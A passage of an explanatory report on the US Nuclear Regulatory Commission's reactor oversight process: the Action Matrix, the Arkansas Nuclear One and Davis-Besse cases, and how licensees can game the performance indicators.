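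Although a Green finding does not by itself bring extra inspection, these differences affected licensees. When about four findings in a year shared the same underlying weakness in how people worked or solved problems, the NRC could declare a "substantive cross-cutting issue" and ask for further action. It did so at 12 of Region IV's 14 plants between 2001 and 2012, but at only 7 of 18 in Region II. Plant managers complained that they had to spend limited resources on matters of very low risk. CBS News reported safety critics' concern that enforcement was arbitrary and that regulators might be missing violations. GAO's data can't show whether Region IV recorded too many findings or Region II too few.

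The NRC agreed to investigate the causes. According to GAO, the NRC gave staff from headquarters and all four regions the same practice cases and asked them to identify the deficiencies and judge their significance. Its analysis, completed in December 2014, confirmed that the regions applied some of the guidance differently. In 2015 the NRC issued guidance and trained inspectors to apply the more-than-minor threshold consistently.

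King credits this effort with notable improvements in consistency. The number of Green findings fell from 2015 onward, and the regions' totals moved closer together. Findings that NRC inspectors identified themselves fell much more steeply than those revealed by equipment failures or plant events. This would be expected if inspectors had become stricter about what counted as a finding, since training them would not prevent equipment failures. But the training was only one cause of the decline. The NRC also changed its rules on imposing new requirements in 2017 and its examples of minor issues in 2019, and the pandemic reduced inspections in 2020. Closer agreement between the regions also does not show that they agreed on the right threshold.

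The NRC gave the training only once, and its effect weakened as new inspectors replaced those who had received it. Surveys and evaluations up to 2023 continued to raise concerns about inconsistent screening.

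## The Action Matrix and escalating inspections

After NRC staff assign a colour to an indicator or finding, they look up the response in the Action Matrix. A reactor's colours place it in one of the first four columns, but senior managers decide whether it belongs in the fifth. The current rules are in NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, issued on 14 May 2026.

| Column | What puts a reactor there | Inspection beyond the baseline | Who meets the licensee |
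| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Licensee Response | All results Green, or White findings that the licensee identified itself | None | Nobody |
| 2. Regulatory Response | One or more other Whites | Procedure 95001 | Branch chief or division director |
| 3. Degraded Performance | One Yellow | Procedure 95002 | Regional administrator |
| 4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | Procedure 95003 | Executive director for operations; the Commission |
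| 5. Unacceptable Performance | A decision by senior managers | Separate oversight while the plant is shut down | Executive director for operations; the Commission |

### From Column 1 to Column 5

In Column 1, the licensee fixes its problems through its corrective action program and receives only the baseline inspection. Until 2026, a White finding usually moved a reactor out of this column, whoever found the problem. The NRC staff proposed a change in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), and in January 2026 the Commission agreed to stop counting White findings that licensees identify themselves. One commissioner supported the change as an incentive in a published vote. The licensee must still determine the cause, and inspectors review its work during a routine inspection. But a fault adds the same risk whoever finds it, so a Column 1 plant may now have had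 a more serious problem than the old rules would have allowed.

In Column 2, an inspector follows procedure 95001 to check that the licensee understands the causes of a White result and that its corrections should prevent a repeat. If so, the reactor can return to Column 1. The inspection can be small. In March 2018, for example, the NRC sent one senior resident inspector to Unit 2 of Arkansas Nuclear One for four days.

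Procedure 95002, for Column 3, also requires the NRC to assess for itself how far a problem extends, such as whether a procedure that disabled one generator is also used on other equipment. The licensee has to consider whether its safety culture contributed. If the inspectors are satisfied, the NRC closes the finding, and the regional administrator or a delegate normally discusses the corrections with the licensee in public. If a licensee stays in Column 3 for three years, the Commission may invite it to explain its performance.

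Originally, two White results in one cornerstone had the same effect as one Yellow. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2023), this rule had no documented technical basis. The staff compared risk estimates and past inspection reports, concluded that three Whites were closer to one Yellow, and raised the threshold to three in 2016. The 2026 revision stopped combining Whites, so a reactor can now have any number of them without leaving Column 2. If several fall in the same cornerstone, the NRC expects the licensee to look for common causes.

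This makes the matrix less useful for catching dangerous combinations. At the imaginary plant where two unrelated mistakes disabled both generators, the NRC would issue two White findings, although together the faults put the plant at four times the Red threshold. Under the original rules, two Whites in one cornerstone would have moved the plant to Column 3. It would now stay in Column 2, and the NRC would normally need a formal exception to treat it as a Column 3 plant.

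The NRC treats the results that lead to Column 4 as signs of widespread decline. The licensee has to write an improvement plan and arrange for outsiders to assess its safety culture. The NRC expects the licensee's managers to meet the Commission, usually within six months. Under procedure 95003, inspectors examine the breadth and depth of the problems and assess the safety culture. They also consider whether the NRC responded properly as the plant declined.

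After the inspection, the NRC must issue a Confirmatory Action Letter, which records what the licensee has promised to do. It must also consider demanding information or ordering a shutdown, but it doesn't have to do either. The plant stays in Column 4 until inspectors have verified the actions in the letter, even if all the original findings have closed. For up to two years afterwards, the NRC's regional office can continue some of the extra oversight, including as much as 200 hours of direct inspection.

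The word "Repetitive" in the column's name is left over from an older rule. Until 2026, a reactor could also enter Column 4 if a cornerstone stayed degraded for more than five quarters and another White result appeared. NRC's *Briefing on Results of the Agency Action Review Meeting (AARM)* (2018) describes how the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts entered Column 4 this way, apparently on White results alone. Those results would now leave it in Column 2.

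Senior NRC managers decide whether a plant belongs in Column 5, because no combination of colours leads there. Even a Red indicator, whose threshold the designers set at a level of risk they considered unacceptable, leads only to Column 4. The NRC staff tried to write objective criteria for unacceptable performance but found it too difficult, so the decision still depends on the kind of judgement that the reform was meant to reduce. The senior managers judge whether the agency still has reasonable assurance that the licensee can protect the public. Grounds for losing that assurance include repeated serious violations, a plant that no longer matches its design, and plant managers who cannot stop old problems from recurring. If the senior managers find performance unacceptable, the NRC orders the plant to shut down, which is the most drastic step in the process.

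### How long a result counts

A finding counts in the Action Matrix from the first day of the quarter in which inspectors present the problem to the licensee at their exit meeting, even if the NRC decides its colour months later. It stops counting when the licensee passes the supplemental inspection.

A finding used to count for at least four quarters. Some inspections took place only once a year, and the designers wanted a result to stay in force until the next one. They also wanted separate findings to overlap, so that several problems within a year would bring a stronger response. The Commission dropped the minimum in March 2023. Findings now close when the supplemental inspection ends, which the NRC says encourages licensees to prepare for it quickly. The change also makes overlaps less likely.

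Because the NRC backdates findings, two can count together even if the first closes before the second is rated. Suppose a plant's only Yellow finding closes in February. In March inspectors present a new problem, which the NRC rates Yellow in June. The new finding counts from 1 January, when the old one was still open, so the plant enters Column 4 as of that date and must undergo the larger inspection.

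Indicators can improve just because time passes. A White scram rate may return to Green when an old scram drops out of the four-quarter total, even if the licensee has not fixed the cause. The NRC then opens a substitute finding of the same colour, which counts until the licensee passes the inspection. If one failure causes both a bad indicator and a finding, the staff generally count it once, at the more serious colour.

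The NRC makes an exception for old design faults that a licensee discovers through a voluntary review, corrects promptly and could not have been expected to find by routine checks. It does not combine such a fault with other results in the matrix, even if the fault is Red, but it still carries out a 95001 or 95002 inspection. The NRC wants licensees to look for these faults before the equipment is needed in an accident.

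### Exceptions and plants already shut down

The NRC can depart from the matrix in rare cases, for instance when the significance determination process does not cover a type of finding. A deviation can increase or reduce the response but cannot move a plant to another column. The regional office must explain in a memorandum what the matrix requires and why it wants to depart from it. The executive director for operations must approve the request and inform the Commission, and the NRC publishes the memorandum. The staff then consider whether the rules need to change. Extra inspection of a technical problem unrelated to the licensee's performance, such as the deteriorating concrete at Seabrook in New Hampshire, does not count as a deviation.

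A separate track, under Manual Chapter 0350, applies to some plants that have shut down because of performance problems. Davis-Besse was on it after 2002. A plant qualifies if four conditions hold:

- it is in Column 4 or 5, or has had a significant operational event
- it has shut down, or the licensee has committed to shutting it down, to deal with the problems
- a regulatory hold, such as an NRC order, is in effect
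- NRC managers decide to use the track.

A special panel then oversees the plant, and inspectors work through a checklist of actions required before restart. Once the licensee has met the conditions, the regional administrator issues a letter authorising restart, though a plant under an order may also need approval from the executive director or the Commission. The panel decides when the plant returns to the ordinary matrix.

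Chapter 0350, a separate oversight track, is not necessarily a worse rating than Column 4. The NRC's rules include two examples in which licensees voluntarily shut down plants to address their performance. One plant stays in Column 4, while NRC managers move the other to Chapter 0350. Every quarter, the managers review whether a plant under Chapter 0350 belongs in Column 5.

### Why the NRC fixed its response in advance

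At Salem and Millstone, the NRC's senior managers had recognised trouble years before the shutdowns but kept waiting for new executives and improvement plans to work. The matrix was meant to prevent such delays by setting the NRC's response before anyone knew which plant it would apply to. After a Yellow finding, a regional administrator who wants to cancel the 95002 inspection because the licensee has promised to improve needs a deviation, which requires a superior's signature and a public explanation.

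The annual Agency Action Review Meeting replaced the Senior Management Meeting. Senior managers still discuss the worst performers there, but they now check that the NRC has taken the right actions instead of deciding which plants need action. The agency also relies less on fines. It often used to issue them long after a violation and for much less than the cost of repairs. The NRC says it now generally reserves fines for cases such as retaliation against employees who raise concerns or deliberate misreporting of information.

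Lochbaum, a frequent critic of the NRC, wrote in 2016 that the Reactor Oversight Process was the second-best thing the agency had done in four decades. In Lochbaum's view, the old system called for little besides observing a plant on the watch list, whereas the matrix forces the agency to act.

The matrix fixes the NRC's response only after a problem is rated above Green, so much of the discretion now lies in deciding what counts as a finding and how serious it is. A plant could have dozens of known problems, as Salem did, and remain in Column 1 if the NRC rated each of them Green. Fixed responses also mean that an inspector who notices a plant getting worse before its results decline can look harder within the baseline programme, but cannot trigger a supplemental inspection based on a general impression.

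### Arkansas Nuclear One, 2013 to 2018

Arkansas Nuclear One, Entergy's two-reactor plant, took more than five years to return to routine oversight after an accident. On 31 March 2013, contractors were moving the stator of Unit 1's generator, its heavy stationary part, when a temporary lifting rig collapsed. The accident killed one worker and injured eight, Arkansas Online reported. According to Power Magazine, the falling stator broke a fire main, which flooded part of Unit 1 and damaged electrical switchgear for Unit 2. It also pulled out the cables connecting both units to a diesel generator kept for a complete loss of power.

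The NRC found that Entergy had not supervised the contractors properly. On 23 June 2014, almost 15 months after the accident, the NRC issued a violation with a Yellow finding at each unit. The accident had also revealed that flood barriers were badly designed, installed or maintained, which led to a second Yellow finding at each unit. Unit 2's scram rate was also White, after three scrams between December 2013 and April 2014.

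One Yellow finding was enough to place a unit in Column 3, and a second moved it to Column 4. The NRC moved both Arkansas Nuclear One units to Column 4 on 4 March 2015, 23 months after the accident (Dricks, 2016, *NRC Issues Comprehensive Inspection Report on Arkansas Nuclear One*). The matrix set the response to two Yellow findings in advance, but the NRC still had to investigate the problems and decide the colour of each finding.

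The NRC carried out its main 95003 inspection in early 2016, and Entergy submitted a recovery plan that May. The Confirmatory Action Letter of 17 June listed 161 actions in six areas. The regional office set up a separate branch to oversee the plant and carried out eight follow-up inspections, roughly one a quarter. NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One* (2018) reports on one that ended in December 2017. The inspectors had to verify that each action had been completed and was effective.

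In early June 2018 the NRC told Entergy that both units were returning to Column 1, after 39 months in Column 4. Many plants had spent two years or more on the old watch list, and recovery under the matrix was also slow. The clearer improvement was that Entergy had a written list of what it had to do to leave Column 4, and the NRC checked every item.

### Where plants stand

According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2018), the two Arkansas units and Pilgrim were the only reactors in Column 4 just before the Arkansas units returned to Column 1 in June 2018. Entergy operated all three. No reactors were in Columns 3, 4 or 5 when the NRC (2026) announced its assessments of 2025 performance on 13 March 2026.

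| Column | Reactors |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 |
| 2 | 5: Hope Creek, South Texas Project 2, V.C. Summer, Watts Bar 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0 |

The total of 95 includes Palisades in Michigan, which had returned to operational status but not yet restarted. The May 2026 revision came too late to affect these results. The 2023 change in how long findings count probably helped, because a reactor can now leave Column 2 as soon as it passes its inspection. Waterford in Louisiana, for example, resolved its problems during 2025 and ended the year in Column 1.

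### What a higher column costs

Licensees pay for much of their own oversight because the NRC charges them for inspectors' time. The NRC billed $213.2 million in fees in fiscal year 2025, but that total does not show how much a higher column adds to a plant's bill. In Entergy's *Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station Returned to Normal Regulatory Oversight*, the plant's top official described "thousands of hours" of extra reviews and inspections over two years. Pilgrim returned to Column 1 in March 2019, when it was already due to close by June.

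The NRC also counts on publicity to motivate licensees. When it stopped publishing details of security findings after the attacks of September 2001, its staff worried that licensees had lost an incentive to perform well. Hoping to restore some of that incentive, they added a row to the security version of the matrix under which the NRC tells state governors about a decline in security and, in more serious cases, the Department of Homeland Security and Congress.

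Most of the evidence on investors is older. Fetter, the credit analyst who testified to the Senate in 1998, linked the watch list to lower share prices and higher borrowing costs, but plants on the list usually also had long shutdowns. Both Arkansas units returned to Column 1 without an NRC shutdown order, so their owner, Entergy, avoided the largest of those costs. Column 4 still got the attention of Entergy's leaders. After the 2016 inspection, its chief executive and several board members met the NRC's senior managers at the company's headquarters.

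## Davis-Besse in 2002 and the changes it forced

The NRC can use the Action Matrix only after an indicator or a finding has revealed a problem. Less than two years after the new process began, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered severe reactor damage that neither had detected.

### The cavity

The cooling water in a pressurized water reactor like Davis-Besse contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. A heavy steel lid, called the vessel head, covers the vessel that holds the core. At Davis-Besse, 69 metal tubes called nozzles pass through this lid for the control rods. If a nozzle cracks, the leaking water usually flashes to steam and leaves dry acid crystals, which do little harm, but acid that stays wet can quickly eat through carbon steel.

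In early March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, contractors were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped sideways. More than six inches of steel should have held it in place. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, completed that September, describes a cavity beside the nozzle, 20 to 30 square inches in area, that went all the way through the steel to a stainless steel lining. The lining had been holding back water at about 2,150 pounds per square inch, which it was not designed to do. It was less than a third of an inch thick, bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking, according to a 2004 GAO review. If it had burst, cooling water would have escaped through the hole, and the core would probably have melted unless the emergency cooling systems worked.

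Those systems also had faults. Senator George Voinovich of Ohio told a Senate hearing in February 2003 that he had been assured they would have prevented a disaster, but later read in a newspaper that an engineer at FirstEnergy, the licensee, doubted it. That October, the NRC issued a Yellow finding because the sump that collects leaked water for reuse could have clogged. *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding and Notice of Violation*, another NRC letter, concerns high-pressure pumps that FirstEnergy had not designed correctly to pump the reused water. The NRC rated the three problems separately, although all three would have mattered at once if the lining had burst.

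### Why the indicators stayed Green

Lochbaum points out that Davis-Besse had only Green results in the first quarter of 2002. For several reasons, the cavity did not turn any of the plant's indicators White.

| Indicators | Why they missed the cavity |
| --- | --- |
| Scrams and unplanned power changes | The lining held, so the corrosion did not upset the running reactor |
| Failures and downtime of safety equipment | They cover systems that respond to an accident, not the vessel head |
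| Coolant radioactivity | It rises when fuel rods leak, not when the vessel corrodes |
| Coolant leakage | The leak was too small to cross the threshold |
| Emergency preparedness | They measure drills, staff and emergency equipment |
| Radiation exposure and releases | They count lapses in control and releases above set doses, not repeated cleaning of leaked acid |
| Security | It concerns protection against attack |

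Leakage was the only measure that bore directly on the problem. Davis-Besse's licence allowed one gallon a minute of unidentified leakage (leakage from an unknown source), and the task force put the White threshold at half that. From May 1999 until the 2002 shutdown, the rate was between 0.1 and 0.3 gallons a minute. Tests had shown that acid from a leaking nozzle could eat away about four inches of steel a year, fast enough to get through the head in 20 months, even when the leak was too small for a plant's instruments to measure directly. A lower threshold would therefore not have been a reliable safeguard. One based on the plant's own history might have helped, because after mid-1999 the leak rate was three to five times its average for 1995 to 1998.

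The task force noted that the indicator would have been White in early 1999, if it had existed then, because leakage reached 0.8 gallons a minute. A White rating would have brought a supplemental inspection. But most of the increase came from a temporary change to the piping of some relief valves, and leakage fell when FirstEnergy reversed the change in May. An inspector could easily have accepted that explanation and closed the matter. The indicator now covers only identified leakage, so a leak from an unknown source would not affect it.

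NRC inspectors recorded many Green findings at Davis-Besse under the new process, but none concerned leakage or boric acid.

### What people saw and did not pursue

Plant staff had plenty of other evidence. From late 1998, airborne boric acid coated the coils of the containment building's air coolers, and workers cleaned them 28 times while the reactor was running. The coolers had also fouled in 1992, when the source was a leaking joint on the vessel head. Acid also clogged the filters of the monitors that sample the air for signs of a leak. Workers normally changed these filters monthly but at times had to change them daily. In May 1999 a reddish-brown material began to appear on the filters. A laboratory identified it as iron oxide, probably from a very small steam leak, which meant that steel was corroding somewhere in the building.

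FirstEnergy mostly treated the symptoms. It moved the sampling points, installed air filters and bypassed the part of the monitors that clogged most often. It also got the NRC to relax the rule on how many leak monitors had to be working.

Many NRC staff knew about the symptoms. The branch chief responsible for the plant noted them repeatedly in a daily logbook over about three years, and five consecutive inspection reports in 1999 discussed the leakage. When the plant shut down for refuelling in April 2000, the senior resident inspector learned of boric acid on the vessel head. One of the licensee's records described about 15 gallons of red-brown deposits and included photographs. The inspector expected the licensee to deal with the acid, did not follow up and, according to the task force, did not tell a supervisor. In 2001 a team inspecting the corrective action program saw a one-line summary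 of the same record but chose to examine other problems.

FirstEnergy had also seen this kind of damage in 1998, when boric acid corroded three of the eight nuts holding a valve together. The NRC issued a violation the next year but never went back to check whether the company's corrections had worked.

The NRC considered Davis-Besse a good performer and so inspected it less closely. In 1999 the agency spent 1,422 inspection hours there, compared with an average of 2,558 at the region's single-reactor sites. For about a year the plant had only one resident inspector, while regional managers concentrated on three other plants that were in long shutdowns. The inspectors the task force interviewed had received no training in boric acid corrosion.

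The new process was only partly to blame. The task force estimated that the corrosion began around 1996, and the plant's last SALP assessment, which ended in January 1997, was highly favourable. Experienced managers using their judgement had missed the problem too. But the change of system did some harm. It came during the April 2000 shutdown and took up inspectors' time. One resident inspector believed that clogged filters and the vessel head were outside the scope of the new inspections, a belief the task force called a misconception. In September 2001 the NRC cancelled its only procedure devoted to boric acid corrosion because inspectors rarely used it.

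The task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC had failed to put together what its own staff knew. The NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, put more weight on poor communication. Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, recalled finding that a resident inspector reported adverse conditions to a regional manager, but other regional managers did not hear of them. Headquarters had also failed to tell the regions what it had required licensees to do about corrosion. Collins (2004), in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, agreed on behalf of the NRC staff that improvements were needed. Bell thought the planned changes addressed boric acid but not the communication failures.

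### False assurances and a delayed shutdown

In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina revealed cracks running around several nozzles. Such cracks can make a nozzle break off. In August the NRC asked the licensees of the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling shutdown, at the end of March 2002.

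FirstEnergy gave the NRC a misleading account of its earlier inspections. Its staff showed still images of clean nozzles, although their videotapes showed heavy red-brown deposits near the centre of the head. In April 2001 they had told a commissioner that workers had cleaned and inspected the head and found no leaks, when workers had only partly cleaned it at each of the last three refuelling shutdowns. The company disclosed in late 2001 that some deposits remained, but not their amount or colour. Under a 2006 agreement with the Justice Department, it paid $28 million and acknowledged that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC.

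These statements account for only the last part of the delay. The task force thought the NRC might have found the damage a few months sooner if it had received accurate information in autumn 2001. By then, NRC staff had known about the symptoms for about three years.

The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December 2001, then accepted FirstEnergy's offer to close on 16 February 2002. In December 2002 the Inspector General's office concluded that the extension was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the company. It also found that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, replied for the Commission that one of the five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The technical staff had agreed unanimously that the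 short delay was safe, and the cracks later matched the sizes and types they had predicted. Meserve accepted that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner. George Mulley, an official in the Inspector General's office, told the trade magazine ENR that the report was accurate but contained no accusation that the staff had sacrificed safety.

GAO had three outside experts examine the risk estimate behind the decision. It concluded that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even the NRC's estimate was above the level the agency generally accepted. The staff had predicted the cracks well, as Meserve said, but their analysis was about nozzles breaking off and did not include the cavity, which turned out to be the greater danger.

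### Fifteen months to a Red finding

The NRC gave the damage a preliminary Red rating on 25 February 2003 and a final one on 29 May, 450 days after workers found the cavity. The agency's present target is 255 days. FirstEnergy did not contest the Red rating. The NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a Red Finding* (2003) estimates that the increase in core damage frequency was above 10⁻⁴ a year for the cavity and between the low 10⁻⁵ and low 10⁻⁴ range for the cracked nozzles.

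Analysts had trouble establishing how fast the cavity had grown. FirstEnergy estimated an average of two inches a year over four years, but laboratory tests under similar conditions had produced rates of up to seven inches a year. The NRC ran its analysis with both high and low values. In 2007 the NRC learned of a consultant's report that FirstEnergy had commissioned for an insurance arbitration. The report concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. If so, quarterly indicators would have had little chance of detecting its growth. However, the iron oxide on the filters suggests that steel had been corroding since at least 1999.

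In 2002 the NRC put Davis-Besse under special oversight through Manual Chapter 0350 before it had assigned a colour. The rules required a significant finding, which the plant did not yet have. The task force approved of the NRC's decision and recommended changing the rule, and the NRC has since changed it.

NRC (2003) reported that a consultant hired by FirstEnergy had reviewed the plant's safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that determine how much attention safety gets. The consultant's team found that the company had taken several steps to improve that culture. The NRC approved the plant's restart in March 2004, after two years of increased oversight and considerable repairs.

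### New inspections and the return of safety culture

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* reports that the task force made 51 recommendations and that senior managers endorsed all but two. The NRC required licensees to examine vessel heads more thoroughly, trained inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion and cracking, and revised its guidance for inspecting how licensees identify and resolve problems. The task force also wanted inspectors to keep following problems that had not become findings. It asked the NRC to consider an indicator for leaks that licensees had found but not fixed, but the current set of indicators does not include one.

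By the time of GAO's 2004 review, the NRC had completed less than half of its planned actions. GAO thought severe corrosion of another vessel head unlikely, but it warned that the NRC still could not detect the early signs of declining safety in general. It recommended that the NRC develop a way to do so. The NRC refused, arguing that direct involvement in those aspects of a licensee's operations "crosses over to a management function". Industry leaders had made much the same argument in 1998.

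The Commission soon moved partway towards GAO's position. In August 2004 it told the staff to cover safety culture more fully, and the changes took effect in July 2006. The NRC divided safety culture into 13 components and placed nine of them under the three cross-cutting areas from the 1999 design. Inspectors now tagged each finding with the weakness that had contributed most to it. For example, if a generator failed because a mechanic had skipped a step in a procedure, the tag might be poor work practices.

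NRC staff then looked for recurring tags. If they also doubted the licensee's efforts to address the weakness, they could declare a substantive cross-cutting issue. The agency had used this label before, but the components gave it a clearer meaning. If the issue appeared in three consecutive assessments, the NRC could ask the licensee to have its safety culture assessed. The issue did not move the plant to another column of the Action Matrix. Inspectors considered the other four components, such as how a licensee manages organisational change, only in supplemental inspections.

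Industry officials objected that this made oversight subjective again. Inspectors had to decide which weakness contributed most to a mistake, and several findings of very low significance could now add up to public criticism of how a plant was run. GAO later found that the NRC declared these issues at a much larger share of plants in Region IV than in Region II, which supports the complaint.

Critics of the NRC thought the changes came too late. GAO had recommended in 1997 that inspectors assess managers' competence, but the NRC didn't look at safety culture systematically until 2006, four years after the discovery at Davis-Besse. The new method still depended on inspectors writing findings. At Davis-Besse they had written none about the leak, so there would have been nothing about it to tag. Tags on the plant's other Green findings might have pointed to the same weak management, but nobody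 can know whether enough of those tags would have matched.

In the mid-2010s the NRC dropped "substantive" from the name and raised the usual threshold from four findings with the same tag to six. Inspectors also recorded fewer Green findings from 2015 onward, which made six harder to reach. A plant is now less likely to be criticized over a few minor findings, but one with a pattern of weak management can also accumulate more of them before the NRC declares an issue.

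## Gaming the indicators and the countermeasures

The indicators at Davis-Besse stayed Green without anyone manipulating them, because none of them measured corrosion. A licensee can also get a Green result by working on the number itself. People use the word "gaming" for four quite different things:

- false reporting, such as leaving a scram out of the quarterly figures
- arguing that an event falls outside the definition of what counts
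- timing an action, or choosing a different one, so that it does not count
- making a real improvement, but only in what the indicator measures.

False reporting is illegal, but the other ways of gaming the indicators can all be within the rules. Timing is probably the most worrying for safety, because it can change how people run the reactor. Extra emergency drills, an example of narrow improvement, raise a licensee's drill score and give its staff useful practice, but the time might have done more good elsewhere.

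### Would an operator hesitate to scram?

Operators who see a problem developing can scram a reactor by hand before the automatic system does, and the scram indicator counts both kinds equally. Senior NRC and industry managers met to discuss this on 28 March 2000, five days before the new process began. Some industry representatives feared that operators would delay a manual scram to avoid adding to the count, according to NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002).

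Waiting would help only if the problem went away, since an automatic scram would count too. The temptation to wait is therefore greatest when operators are unsure, which is when a regulator wants them to shut down. A 2001 question in the NRC's archive describes operators who were reducing power for a planned refuelling shutdown and meant to finish with a manual scram at 25% power. At 28%, a report from the field made them think equipment was about to fail, so they scrammed at once. The problem turned out to be minor, but the scram counted because it took place above the 25% level in their procedure.

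One scram seldom changes the indicator's colour, because a reactor that runs all year needs four to turn White. Licensees have long had another reason to avoid scrams, because a reactor earns nothing while shut down. The indicator would add most to that pressure at a reactor with three recent scrams, where hesitating to scram could be especially dangerous.

The industry proposed counting "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead. NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) defines these as unplanned responses to abnormal conditions that take a reactor from critical to shut down within 15 minutes of the first step to stop the reaction. The definition did not mention scrams or distinguish manual from automatic ones. A second proposed indicator would have covered shutdowns in which the plant lost its normal means of removing heat.

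The pilot of the new definitions ran for six months from October 2000 at 21 reactors, which the NRC counted as 13 plants. The old and new indicators counted the same eight scrams. The NRC staff also reviewed the event reports for all 92 of the industry's scrams in 2000 before the pilot. They found 13, or 14%, that licensees probably would not have reported under the new definition. A simple clarification would have restored six of these to the count, but the NRC and the industry could not find simple wording that worked for the other seven.

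In March 2002 the NRC announced that it had rejected both replacements. It concluded that they would miss scrams, would not resolve the worry about hesitation, and would probably increase the risk of unintended consequences. The NRC did not explain how they would increase that risk, but the 15-minute limit is a likely reason, since operators could have kept a shutdown out of the count by inserting the control rods more slowly.

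The pilot could not show whether operators hesitate to scram a reactor. The NRC kept assessing the pilot plants with the old indicators, so their operators had the same incentives as before. The industry's fear was reasonable, but the NRC's two summaries of the dispute cite no case of an operator delaying a scram to protect an indicator's colour rating.

The pilot exposed undercounting in the existing indicator of scrams with a loss of normal heat removal. Based on experience from 1987 to 1995, the NRC expected about 2.4 such scrams at the pilot plants in six months. Licensees reported two under a revised definition and none under the old one. Both should have counted under the old definition too, but its unclear wording led licensees to leave them out. The NRC adopted the revised wording.

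A ruling posted in February 2001 for Diablo Canyon in California made the scram count depend on how operators shut the reactor down during storms, which can clog the cooling water intake with kelp. If operators had already cut power below 25% and then shut the reactor down gradually, the shutdown would not count as a scram, but if they tripped the reactor, it would count in both scram indicators. The exemption made sense because the plant's owner had worked hard to avoid sudden shutdowns, but it also gave operators a reason to prefer the slower method in a storm.

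### The 72-hour rule

Timing matters more for the indicator for unplanned power changes. A licensee normally has to count a change of more than 20% of full power if it begins less than 72 hours after the discovery of the underlying problem. The Nuclear Energy Institute says plants typically need 72 hours to assess a problem and to prepare, review and approve a repair. But its guideline also tells licensees that only the elapsed time matters, not how much planning they do. A power reduction after two days of careful preparation therefore counts, even though one after three days of little work may not. This gives a licensee that found a fault 60 hours ago a reason to delay reducing power until the 72 hours have passed.

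The table gives six cases from the NRC's archive.

| Reactor | Reason for the power cut | Time before the power cut | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unnamed, February 2002 | A steam valve drifted from its fully open position | 76.5 hours after discovery | Not counted |
| Beaver Valley 2, April 2001 | An electrical fault in a pump's circuit breaker | About 51 hours after discovery | Counted |
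| Oconee 1, September 2004 | A precautionary inspection of pipes | Two days after detailed planning began | Not counted |
| Nine Mile Point 1, June 2004 | A pump under repair | 8 days after the repair began, 2 days after a replacement pump failed its test | Not counted |
| Turkey Point 3, August 2001 | A hydrogen leak from the generator | 30 days after staff formally recorded the leak, 2 days after they found the crack behind it | Not counted |
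| Unnamed, October 2002 | A leaking seal on a feedwater pump | 10 months after discovery, 44 minutes after staff noticed that it was suddenly worse | Counted |

Most of the disputes were about when the 72-hour period started. In the valve case, the licensee expected the valve to settle as power rose, as similar valves had done before. The resident inspectors argued that its failure to settle was a new problem, which started a new 72-hour period. They lost, partly because the licensee had a team preparing for the possibility that the valve would not settle.

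At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the licensee needed to make a repair and offered the dispatcher, who matches power plants' output to demand, that weekend or the next. The dispatcher chose the first, and the licensee classed the power reduction as ordinary "load following", which does not count toward the indicator. An inspector questioned this, and the ruling went against the licensee because its own broken equipment had caused the reduction. At Oconee, the dispatcher had also asked for the earlier of two dates, and the licensee won. The official answer mentions only the dispatcher's request, but a better reason for treating the cases differently is that nothing at Oconee had broken.

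Waiting is not always bad, since a hurried repair can introduce mistakes. The plant's licence also sets deadlines for fixing important safety equipment, regardless of the indicator. A licensee has most freedom over faults that the licence does not cover, such as the leak at Turkey Point in Florida, where the plant manager had to set the limits for a shutdown. The leak grew from 1,665 to 4,421 cubic feet a day while workers searched for its source and used fans to disperse the hydrogen, which can explode. They do not seem to have been waiting for the indicator's time limit to pass, since it had passed weeks earlier.

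None of these cases proves that a licensee delayed a power cut to avoid a count. The 76.5 hours in the valve case look suspicious but also fit the licensee's explanation. The archive also cannot show how common such timing is, because it contains only the cases that someone asked about. Plant logs would be better evidence. If licensees were timing their power cuts, the logs should show unusually few just before the 72-hour limit and unusually many just after it.

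The Nuclear Energy Institute's 2013 guideline should make that easier to check. It requires licensees to have objective evidence, such as logs or meeting minutes, of when they discovered a problem and when they began to cut power. It also restarts the clock if a slowly worsening fault suddenly gets much worse and the licensee has no plan for cutting power.

In the NRC's 1999 trial, the number of unplanned power changes matched managers' opinions of the plants well, but the figures came from before the count had any consequences under the new process. If licensees have since learned to schedule power changes around the rule, the indicator may be less informative than when the NRC chose it.

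### Arguing over what counts

The main defence against self-serving interpretations is the jointly written guideline. A licensee and the NRC's regional office first try to settle a disagreement themselves. If they can't, they send it as a question to a joint working group, whose approved answers become part of the guideline. By January 2007 the numbering of these questions had passed 420. While a question about a power change is pending, a licensee that is confident of winning can leave the event out of its figures if it notes the question in its report.

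Some of the disputes depend on fine technical points. During tests at Salem 2 in November 2003, a control rod dropped into the core and the operators then scrammed the reactor by hand. Scrams count only while a reactor is critical. The resident inspectors thought this one should count, citing the control room log, which described the reactor as critical. The licensee won the dispute by using data from the plant computer to show that the chain reaction was no longer sustaining itself when the rod fell.

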